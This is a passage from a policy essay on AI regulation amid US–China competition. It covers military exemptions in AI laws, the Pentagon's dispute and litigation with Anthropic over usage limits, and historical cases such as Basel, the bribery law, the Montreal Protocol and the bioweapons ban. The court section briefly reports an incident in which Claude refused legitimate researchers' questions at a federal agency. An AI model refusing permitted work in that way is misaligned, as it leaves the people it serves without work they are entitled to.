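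Americans tend to discount Chinese rules as well. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how China's registration system began as a light requirement after a product's launch. It turned into licensing when regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". The institute treats this as a warning of what could happen if the White House vetted American models, rather than as a sign that China is being careful. It therefore uses a strict Chinese rule to argue against a strict American one, which is the opposite of what reassurance is supposed to do.

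American experts also disagree about whether China is racing at all. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times*, says he hears suspicions that China's focus on practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders are less interested in AGI than Americans are. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts this and thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by design. If Remler is right, China's restraint today is poor evidence of what it would do with more chips.

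The most hopeful claim is that caution in one country strengthens cautious people in the other. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander suggests that American safety rules might give pro-safety factions in China more room, since China is also debating whether it can adopt safety measures without losing the race. This is plausible, and similar to what Putnam saw at Bonn. A *TIME* article Alexander cites, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must The US," is a small example of someone making the argument in the other direction. But the article shows only that the argument was made, and Alexander doesn't name a Chinese official or ministry that won a dispute by pointing to an American law.

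In the clearest recent case of both governments becoming more worried about AI, they were reacting to what a model could do, and neither needed the other to pass a law first. In May 2026 officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had led to discussions about an emergency channel for AI. To show that a law can have a similar effect, researchers would need evidence such as a Chinese draft regulation that became stricter after an American law passed, with officials citing that law as a reason.

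## What changes when the regulator also buys military AI?

A government that races abroad and regulates at home usually also buys AI for its armed forces. Its defense ministry can get much of what it wants from developers by contract, without asking a legislature. It can favor one supplier, demand more security than civilian law requires, or insist that a supplier drop its limits on how the military uses a product.

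According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top-secret work, which is more scrutiny than any American AI law requires. Then on January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. In effect, this set a rule for the industry without a vote in Congress.

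A supplier's consent is a kind of ratification in Putnam's broad sense, because an army can't easily use a commercial model that nobody will sell it. But a buyer with several suppliers can play them off against each other. Suppose two developers compete for military work worth 10 in total, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 4 in reputation and staff if it sells without limits. If both insist on limits and the department accepts them, they share the work and get 5 each. If only one insists, it gets nothing, and the other takes all the work and gets 6. If both give in, they get 1 each. Each company does better by giving in whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma between companies, and it can arise without a foreign rival.

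A law that imposed the same limits on both companies would solve their problem, since each would get 5. But most AI laws don't apply to the military.

### What civilian laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor operates them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act applies if the police later use an army's system for ordinary law enforcement. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to both civilians and armies also has to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

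California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, though it has no explicit military exemption. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect national security. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced, exempted work under Defense Department contracts unless the system helped decide who got a job or a home. These exemptions partly reflect states' limited power to regulate the US military.

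China's 2023 measures on generative AI reach a similar result without mentioning the military. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. China's Data Security Law leaves the regulation of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

A civilian safety law can therefore restrain a country's developers while revealing little about the programs a rival fears most. Armies do now buy versions of commercial models, so if a law makes a developer test its models for cyberattack skills, the results are some evidence of what the military could do with a related model. But Chinese officials probably also want to know whether American commanders would let AI choose targets, and they can't learn that from a civilian law.

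The Department of War buys AI, and Gottheimer's bill would also give it a role in civilian regulation, because the bill's reviewer, the NSA, is part of the department. A developer that had refused the department's contract terms might worry about a slow or hostile review. Nothing in the bill as described suggests that it is meant to enable such treatment, but a civilian reviewer would avoid the conflict of interest.

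### The rules armed forces set for themselves

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this approval, such as supervised defenses against missile attacks on ships and bases.

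The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to using a language model to search through Americans' data. As an internal policy, it binds the department only as long as the department's leaders keep it.

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. These governments promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, it has no inspectors, and China has not endorsed it.

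Less is publicly known about China's rules. China has not published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09, and outsiders can't tell what reviews its weapons go through. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on conventional weapons, China urged restraint in military AI and said that humans should keep control of weapons. Its working paper the next year divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, is impossible to stop, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so a ban on it would barely restrict China.

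Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't cover most military uses of AI.

### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Its policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models.

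In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

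Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that the second threat implies that Claude is essential to national security, not a danger to it.

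Anthropic refused publicly on February 26, writing that it could not agree "in good conscience". According to Fox News, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides were fighting over permission for things neither planned to do, though the permission would still matter if a later secretary had different plans.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defense. He signed the formal designations on March 3. The next day, the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

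Most of the department's leverage came from its contractors. The agreement itself was worth at most $200 million to Anthropic, but the company gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A defense ministry that can tell its suppliers whom to do business with has far more power over a developer than it would have through its purchases alone.

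### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results differed.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
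| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Exclusion in force, request for rehearing pending |

Congress passed Section 3252 because it worried that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The Defense Department's original instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth used this law, written mainly for foreign enemies, against Anthropic, an American company. Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She added that the department is free to choose another supplier.

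The D.C. Circuit based its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on the broader wording of the 2018 act. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the reason. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

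This reasoning does not fit the dispute well, because the two limits Anthropic defended were in its contract, not in its model. Its lawyer told the judges at the May hearing that the limit on autonomous warfare could not currently be built into the model, Courthouse News reports. The majority instead relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court in California had examined what appears to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

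Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. But in the California case nobody disputed that each update is an entirely new model, and the department and its cloud providers test each one before approving it.

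For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, while other federal agencies may use it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

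### A race with a rival or a dispute over control?

Some evidence suggests that foreign competition led the government to lower its safety margins. The January strategy that introduced the "any lawful use" clause presents military AI as a race and argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is the trade-off between speed and safety in the race models. The United States was also at war with Iran by the time the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, and the court cited "an active military conflict". A war is a reason to want fewer limits immediately, although Iran isn't a serious competitor in building advanced AI.

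The government's statements about Anthropic itself are mostly about control. Trump wrote that he would never let the company "dictate" how the military fights. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Michael complained in a memo that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law and a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. In the passages the court quotes, none of the three mentions China or any other competitor in AI.

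Michael later said that by a role in approving operations he meant that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The company may have intended this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably find it unacceptable to phone a supplier during a battle, whether or not a foreign rival was close behind in AI.

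The exclusion is also hard to explain as an attempt to win the AI race. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and a government that cared mainly about staying ahead would have tried hard to keep them. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI as it competes with China. They were supporting Anthropic in court, so they had a reason to argue this, but the government's own behavior supports their argument. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model while the rest of the Department of War was removing the company's products.

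Judge Lin's explanation is that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Retaliation and a dispute over control are both domestic motives, but what officials wrote before the designation supports the control dispute somewhat better, since the emails show months of real bargaining over contract terms. Retaliation better explains why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from contractors' civilian business, which had no bearing on how the military could use Claude.

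The department and Anthropic therefore seem to disagree mainly about who sets the limits, although fear of falling behind probably helped produce the clause that started the dispute. The terms other suppliers got would be a good test. If the department accepted similar limits from OpenAI but kept the right to interpret them, then it objected more to Anthropic's control than to the limits. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, who runs a competing company, called this "safety theater" in an internal memo.

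Safety margins may fall whatever the motive was. Without limits in the contract, the military must follow the laws of war, surveillance law and its own directives, but not the civilian AI laws that exempt it. "All lawful uses" then includes any autonomous weapon that the laws of war permit and the department's own officials approve. Other suppliers can also see what happened to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 act against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

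Whatever the US government's motive, Chinese officials who followed the case saw it punish a developer for refusing to permit autonomous weapons, which makes an American promise of restraint harder to believe. Anthropic's limits would have been weak reassurance anyway, since the company couldn't check whether the military respected them. Still, the lawsuit made public facts that no AI law requires anyone to disclose, including what the military's usage policy allowed and how the department tests new models.

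### Do armies want safe AI anyway?

An army has its own reasons to want AI that works. A weapon that picks the wrong target can kill the soldiers who use it, and commanders avoid tools they don't trust. The department and its cloud providers therefore test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it. If armies generally do this, they may hold developers to higher standards than civilian law does, and developers earn money by meeting those standards. Some safety work would then continue during a race even without a mandate.

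Both sides in the dispute said they wanted reliability, but they meant different things. According to Steptoe, the department feared that a model might cost lives by refusing an order during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly supports the government, arguing that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Anthropic feared that a model might carry out an order badly. Training a model to refuse less makes it more reliable in the department's sense, but could make it more dangerous if it carries out orders badly.

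Testing can also fail to show whether a model is as reliable as an army wants. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them. They were explaining why the department had to trust its supplier. But the government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model of its kind. If the lawyers were right, the department can't confirm that any of these models meets its standards, including those from companies that might replace Anthropic.

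An army's self-interest also protects against only some of the dangers. It gives the army a strong reason to prevent errors that harm its own troops, but a weaker one to prevent errors that harm civilians in other countries, just as the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' extended model neglect how their safety work benefits others. It offers no protection against mass surveillance, which becomes more effective as the AI gets more reliable. An army's standards can also drop when it is in a hurry. Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon when the military need is urgent.

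## What happened when earlier national rules met foreign competition?

The United States has several times restricted its own companies or armed forces while foreign competitors did not face the same limits, as with bank capital, foreign bribery, ozone-depleting chemicals and biological weapons. All four cases ended in an international agreement, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens, because people forget the national rules that no other country copied.

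### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses on bad loans before depositors lose anything. When Mexico announced in 1982 that it couldn't repay its debts, several of the largest American banks had lent developing countries more than their entire capital. Congress agreed to put more money into the International Monetary Fund, which was helping those countries, but it also passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. The act required regulators to set minimum levels of capital and, under a section of *International Lending Supervision* in the US Code, to consider a bank's loans to foreign countries when judging whether it had enough. It also directed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to encourage other governments to strengthen their own banks.

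American banks complained that Japanese competitors held much less capital and could therefore lend more cheaply. If an American bank must fund $6 of every $100 it lends with capital, and a Japanese bank only $3, the American bank needs an extra $3 from shareholders. If shareholders expect a return 8 percentage points higher than depositors do, that costs the bank 24 cents a year on each $100 lent, which matters in lending to large companies, where margins are thin. The real difference was probably smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. Japanese banks won more than a third of international lending in the 1980s, but Japan's high savings would have helped them under any rules.

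In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Kapstein argued that new financial products had made national rules largely ineffective at keeping global banks safe. The political scientist David Singer later built a theory in which regulators work for a legislature that will intervene if banks look likely to fail or if they lose too much business to foreigners.

Suppose Congress intervenes when required capital is below 6 percent, and banks can get it to intervene when their requirement exceeds their foreign competitors' by more than 2 points. If foreign banks hold 5 percent, regulators can choose anything from 6 to 7. If foreign banks hold 3 percent, American banks will tolerate at most 5, and no level satisfies both. Regulators can then avoid intervention only by persuading foreign regulators to raise their requirements. Singer therefore expects regulators to seek international rules when confidence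 in banks is falling and less regulated foreign banks are becoming stronger competitors, as in the mid-1980s. Talks on capital rules for securities firms, which he also studied, failed in 1992. The American regulator had less to fear from foreign competition in that industry, which fits the theory, though two cases can't establish it.

On January 8, 1987, American regulators and the Bank of England proposed a common ratio of capital to the size and riskiness of a bank's business. In Hansard's *International Banking Supervision*, a British minister called this an important advance towards international standards. Even two friendly governments had to define capital in detail. A technical paper in the archive of the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, covers shares, retained earnings and minority stakes in subsidiaries separately.

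Japan had a strong reason to join the United States and Britain, because the two governments could have applied their standard to foreign banks in New York and London, which Japanese banks couldn't easily leave. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the leading economies, agreed that international banks would hold capital worth 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on shares they owned as capital.

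The accord spread widely, but it is doubtful that it removed the handicap. Feldberg (1990), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, called it the major accomplishment so far in harmonizing supervision. *International Banking Regulation*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that more than 100 countries adopted it but argues that it failed to put banks on equal competitive terms and encouraged them to take more risk without holding much more capital. Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 percent from the events leading up to the accord, which is hard to explain if the accord removed those banks' advantage.

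This case fits the handicap claim, at least in that the banks' complaints moved regulators to act. It supports the bargaining-chip claim less well, since Washington and London did not offer to change their own capital rules in return for changes to Japan's. They could bargain instead with access to their markets, which Japan wanted.

### Foreign bribery

After the Watergate investigations, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments worth over $300 million, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. No other major exporter had such a law, and Germany and France let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

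The General Accounting Office reported in 1981 that over 30 percent of the companies it surveyed that had foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the act. Companies that wanted a weaker law had a reason to report losses. Studies of actual trade disagree with each other. John Graham found in 1984 that the act had not hurt American companies' competitive performance abroad. But Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found that American business activity in bribery-prone countries fell after 1977, using measures that included foreign investment and aircraft exports. Hines's result is a little more convincing because he used several measures, but other changes in those countries may also have contributed to the decline.

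Companies spent the next decade trying to weaken the law, and in 1988 they partly succeeded when Congress narrowed their liability for bribes paid by their agents. In the same legislation, Congress urged the president to negotiate an anti-bribery agreement in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Once repeal looked unlikely, some companies tried to get other countries to adopt the rule. Fritz Heimann, a lawyer at General Electric, helped found Transparency International, which campaigned for such an agreement.

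America's competitors held out for almost 20 years. One would expect this in a prisoner's dilemma, because a European exporter that was sure its American competitor wouldn't pay had even more to gain from a bribe. More than 30 countries signed the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, but only after domestic corruption scandals had embarrassed several European governments.

Many of them then did little to enforce it. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's deals with Saudi Arabia, citing national security. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) found that countries were about 20 times more likely to enforce their own bribery laws once American prosecutors had acted against one of their companies. American law reaches many foreign companies because they sell shares on American exchanges. In 2008, for example, the German company Siemens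 agreed to pay American authorities $800 million. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of American pressure, since prosecutors probably chose countries where they could get evidence and cooperation. But the difference is so large that American pressure probably explains some of it.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the act for 180 days, arguing that excessive enforcement harmed American competitiveness. The department resumed in June under guidelines that, among other things, considered whether a bribe had deprived an identifiable American company of a fair chance to compete. Foreign competitors are the most likely targets of such cases. Six weeks after the order, Britain, France and Switzerland responded by setting up a joint anti-corruption task force. The pause would have given them a reason to relax their own laws if those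 laws had depended on American enforcement, but over the years the laws had gained their own prosecutors and supporters. A foreign AI safety mandate might outlast a change of policy in Washington for the same reason.

The US ban on foreign bribery probably put American companies at a disadvantage, but nobody agrees on how much. The case weakens the claim that a domestic rule works as a costly signal. Other governments had little reason to doubt that the US government meant to stop American companies from paying bribes, but for two decades this didn't persuade them to stop their own companies from doing so. China has never joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. It made foreign bribery a crime in 2011 but has rarely prosecuted it.

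### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. American consumers began to avoid CFCs, and in 1978 the government banned most uses in aerosols. European governments rejected the American approach.

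Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban on CFC sprays. DuPont, which made more than half of American CFCs, was left with too much factory capacity, and CFC prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade. However, consumers and companies such as Johnson Wax had started to abandon CFC sprays before the ban, so some of the loss would have happened anyway. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers made them near their customers. The Americans therefore probably lost share because their home market shrank while European companies such as ICI kept theirs, which is a milder handicap than losing customers to a foreign competitor.

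DuPont at first resisted further rules. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to extend the restrictions beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organize a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The threat of new rules faded under President Reagan, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In a position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected ozone depletion to be gradual, leaving time to wait for better science.

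In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By the following summer, DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, came out in favor of international limits. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that American companies preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic ones they expected, which would not have applied to their foreign competitors.

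DuPont also hoped to profit. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies could make them. But customers would pay that price only if governments everywhere took CFCs off the market. According to DeSombre, DuPont restarted its research on substitutes only in 1986, after international negotiations were under way, though people often assume it already had them ready. Maxwell and Briscoe note that its scientists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to sell at the time.

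DuPont still opposed restrictions on American companies alone. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", as quoted in Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*. Washington was also divided. In a 1987 memo, *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone*, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had to argue that it was too late for the United States to reverse the position it had taken in the negotiations.

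European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in CFC substitutes, and they accepted limits on world production only if output could keep growing. American support for a global rule therefore made them more suspicious, at least for a while. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 nonetheless required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont backed the protocol partly because American officials could assure it that European producers would not gain an advantage.

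In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Three weeks earlier its chairman had said that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company changed its position after a scientific report found that ozone was already thinning over populated areas of the northern hemisphere. Glas, in *DuPont's position on CFCs*, then urged all nations to ratify the Montreal Protocol faster, which would also have put limits on DuPont's competitors sooner.

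The company did not get everything it wanted. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them, which destroyed the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Similarly, an AI developer that asks for safety rules may not get the ones it wants.

Of the four cases, ozone has the best evidence that a domestic rule that handicaps a country's own companies can lead to an international agreement. But the aerosol ban led to no such agreement for eight years. The companies it had hurt spent most of that time fighting new rules, and they changed their minds after the ozone hole made stricter American rules likely.

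### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stockpile and limit itself to defensive research, although no treaty yet required this. The country lost little militarily because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers worried that germ weapons would be more useful to poorer countries that could not afford nuclear ones.

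Hardly any companies sold biological weapons, so no industry fought the decision, and none had a reason to make sure the Soviet Union did the same. In 1971 the Soviet government dropped its demand that any treaty cover chemical weapons too. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing or possessing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat developed weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical business, and the wider program employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western intelligence learned how big the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected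 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

Nixon's decision was sincere and visible, and some 2,000 researchers and technicians lost their jobs because of it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe it and assumed the Americans had only hidden their program better. Alibek was a student in 1969, so he is a better witness to what the program's staff later told each other than to how the Politburo made its decision. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever they believed. Either way, the decision failed as a signal because outsiders could see the United States closing the laboratories they knew about but couldn't rule out others.

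Companies became involved later, when governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s and American drug companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft inspection rules, arguing that inspections would put confidential business information and national security at risk without catching cheaters.

### Companies that want their competitors regulated

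According to DeSombre, the United States tries hardest to spread an environmental rule abroad when environmentalists want it for its own sake and companies already bound by it want their foreign competitors to bear the same costs. She calls the two groups Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both supported bans on legal alcohol sales. *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (DeSombre, 1995) examined 13 American laws that restricted imports from countries without certain conservation measures, and found that the laws were more than disguised industry protectionism.

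In Putnam's domestic game, companies that oppose a rule binding only them may support a treaty that extends it to their foreign competitors, which makes ratification easier and enlarges the win-set. In the worked example at q = 0.40, lobbying reduced any strict government's payoff by 5, making laxness the better choice whatever the rival did. If developers instead lobby only when their foreign competitors are free of similar rules, a strict government loses the 5 only when its rival is lax. Nothing changes if the rival is lax, but if the rival is strict, strictness is now worth 54 instead of 49, which beats the 49.2 from being lax. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which both governments can be strict if they trust each other.

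Stevis, in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, reviews DeSombre's book of the same name, which explains when other countries adopt US rules. DeSombre argues that the United States succeeds when it can credibly threaten sanctions in a market that it dominates and that the rule concerns. The alliance also helps, because companies that would gain from the sanctions push the government to carry them out. DeSombre finds little sign that other countries comply because they consider a rule legitimate. Stevis objects that her account mostly ignores the state's own interests, and doubts that the experience of a dominant country applies to weaker ones. DeSombre's cases also tend to be ones in which other countries resisted, so she may underestimate how often they adopt a rule because they want its benefits.

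The table compares how long agreement took and what other countries risked by refusing.

| Case | Domestic rule to agreement | What refusing could cost | Later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | 5 years | Access to New York and London | Banks took more risk within the rules |
| Foreign bribery | 20 years | Very little at first | Weak enforcement |
| Ozone | 9 years | Trade in CFCs | Smuggling |
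| Biological weapons | 3 years | Nothing | The secret Soviet program |

Among the three commercial cases, agreement took longest where states had the least to lose by refusing, as DeSombre's theory predicts. States agreed on the biological weapons treaty fastest, perhaps because they could easily sign it and then ignore it.

The delays also show that binding companies at home is not enough to make them seek the same rule for their competitors. They will prefer to have the rule repealed while that looks possible. Exporters attacked the bribery act for a decade before some of them campaigned for a treaty. CFC producers also fought regulation until strict domestic rules seemed inevitable. In banking, regulators took the lead, and the banks mainly complained.

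Companies' support doesn't guarantee compliance either. DeSombre reports that in some American ports in the 1990s, the trade in smuggled CFCs was second in value only to drugs, and industry estimates suggested that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market. Much of the demand came from garages refilling old car air conditioners, because American taxes had roughly tripled the price of many of the chemicals. She expected the problem to shrink as those cars wore out.

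Falkner (2005) adds in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' technology choices shaped the ozone rules and were also shaped by them. Governments could agree to phase out CFCs because a few companies were able to replace them. If no company had been able to, pressure from Baptists and bootleggers might have produced a much weaker treaty.

### How AI differs

Some leading AI developers already support certain federal and international rules, which looks like the start of a shift like DuPont's. But American developers can still hope that Congress will override state laws or that a federal law will be mild. If the earlier cases are a guide, they will push harder for rules that bind Chinese companies once they have given up hope of avoiding strict rules at home. DuPont also had an expensive new product to sell, and a ban on the old one created a market for it. A safety test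 earns a developer much less, unless nervous customers pay more for tested models or a rule shuts out competitors that can't pass.

Even the quickest commercial case took five years, while the American lead in AI is six to seven months. An agreement that took as long as the Basel Accord would probably cover models very different from those that prompted it. The Montreal Protocol addresses this problem by letting two-thirds of its members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, which binds all members without new ratification. The members used this procedure to turn a 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phaseout by 1996, three years before the original deadline for the cut. A similar procedure could keep an AI computing threshold up to date, but the United States and China would each want a veto, and in a two-party agreement neither could outvote the other.

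Military value makes restraint in AI harder as well. CFCs had little strategic value, and Nixon gave up biological weapons that his government thought it could do without. Neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks it can do without advanced AI. Of the four cases, biological weapons are nonetheless the most similar to AI in how hard compliance is to verify, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same data center can serve customers or train a dangerous model. Data centers are harder to hide than laboratories because they use so much power, but an inspector who finds one still has to learn what its chips are being used for.

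Encouragingly, only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, just as fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC business. Governments can bargain more easily with a handful of companies than with the thousands that might pay a bribe, and can more easily notice if one of them breaks the rules. However, anyone can copy an open-weight model, while a small country could not so easily make its own CFC substitutes.

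The biggest difference between these cases and AI is probably leverage. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, and European exporters wanted to sell shares to American investors. Chinese AI developers need the American market much less, and supplying the chips they do need would help China catch up. A conditional mandate would give Beijing a reason to comply only if Beijing valued American restraint for its own sake.

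One of the failures DeSombre describes may be a better guide to AI than the Montreal Protocol. The United States tried to make other countries regulate tuna fishing within their own coastal waters, and they refused. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Chinese data center for Chinese users is in a similar position, except that it may still need foreign chips.

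## What do the US–China talks on AI show?

China's need for foreign chips has affected its talks with the United States about AI since the first official round, in Geneva in May 2024. Xi had seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI when he met President Biden near San Francisco six months earlier. But four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

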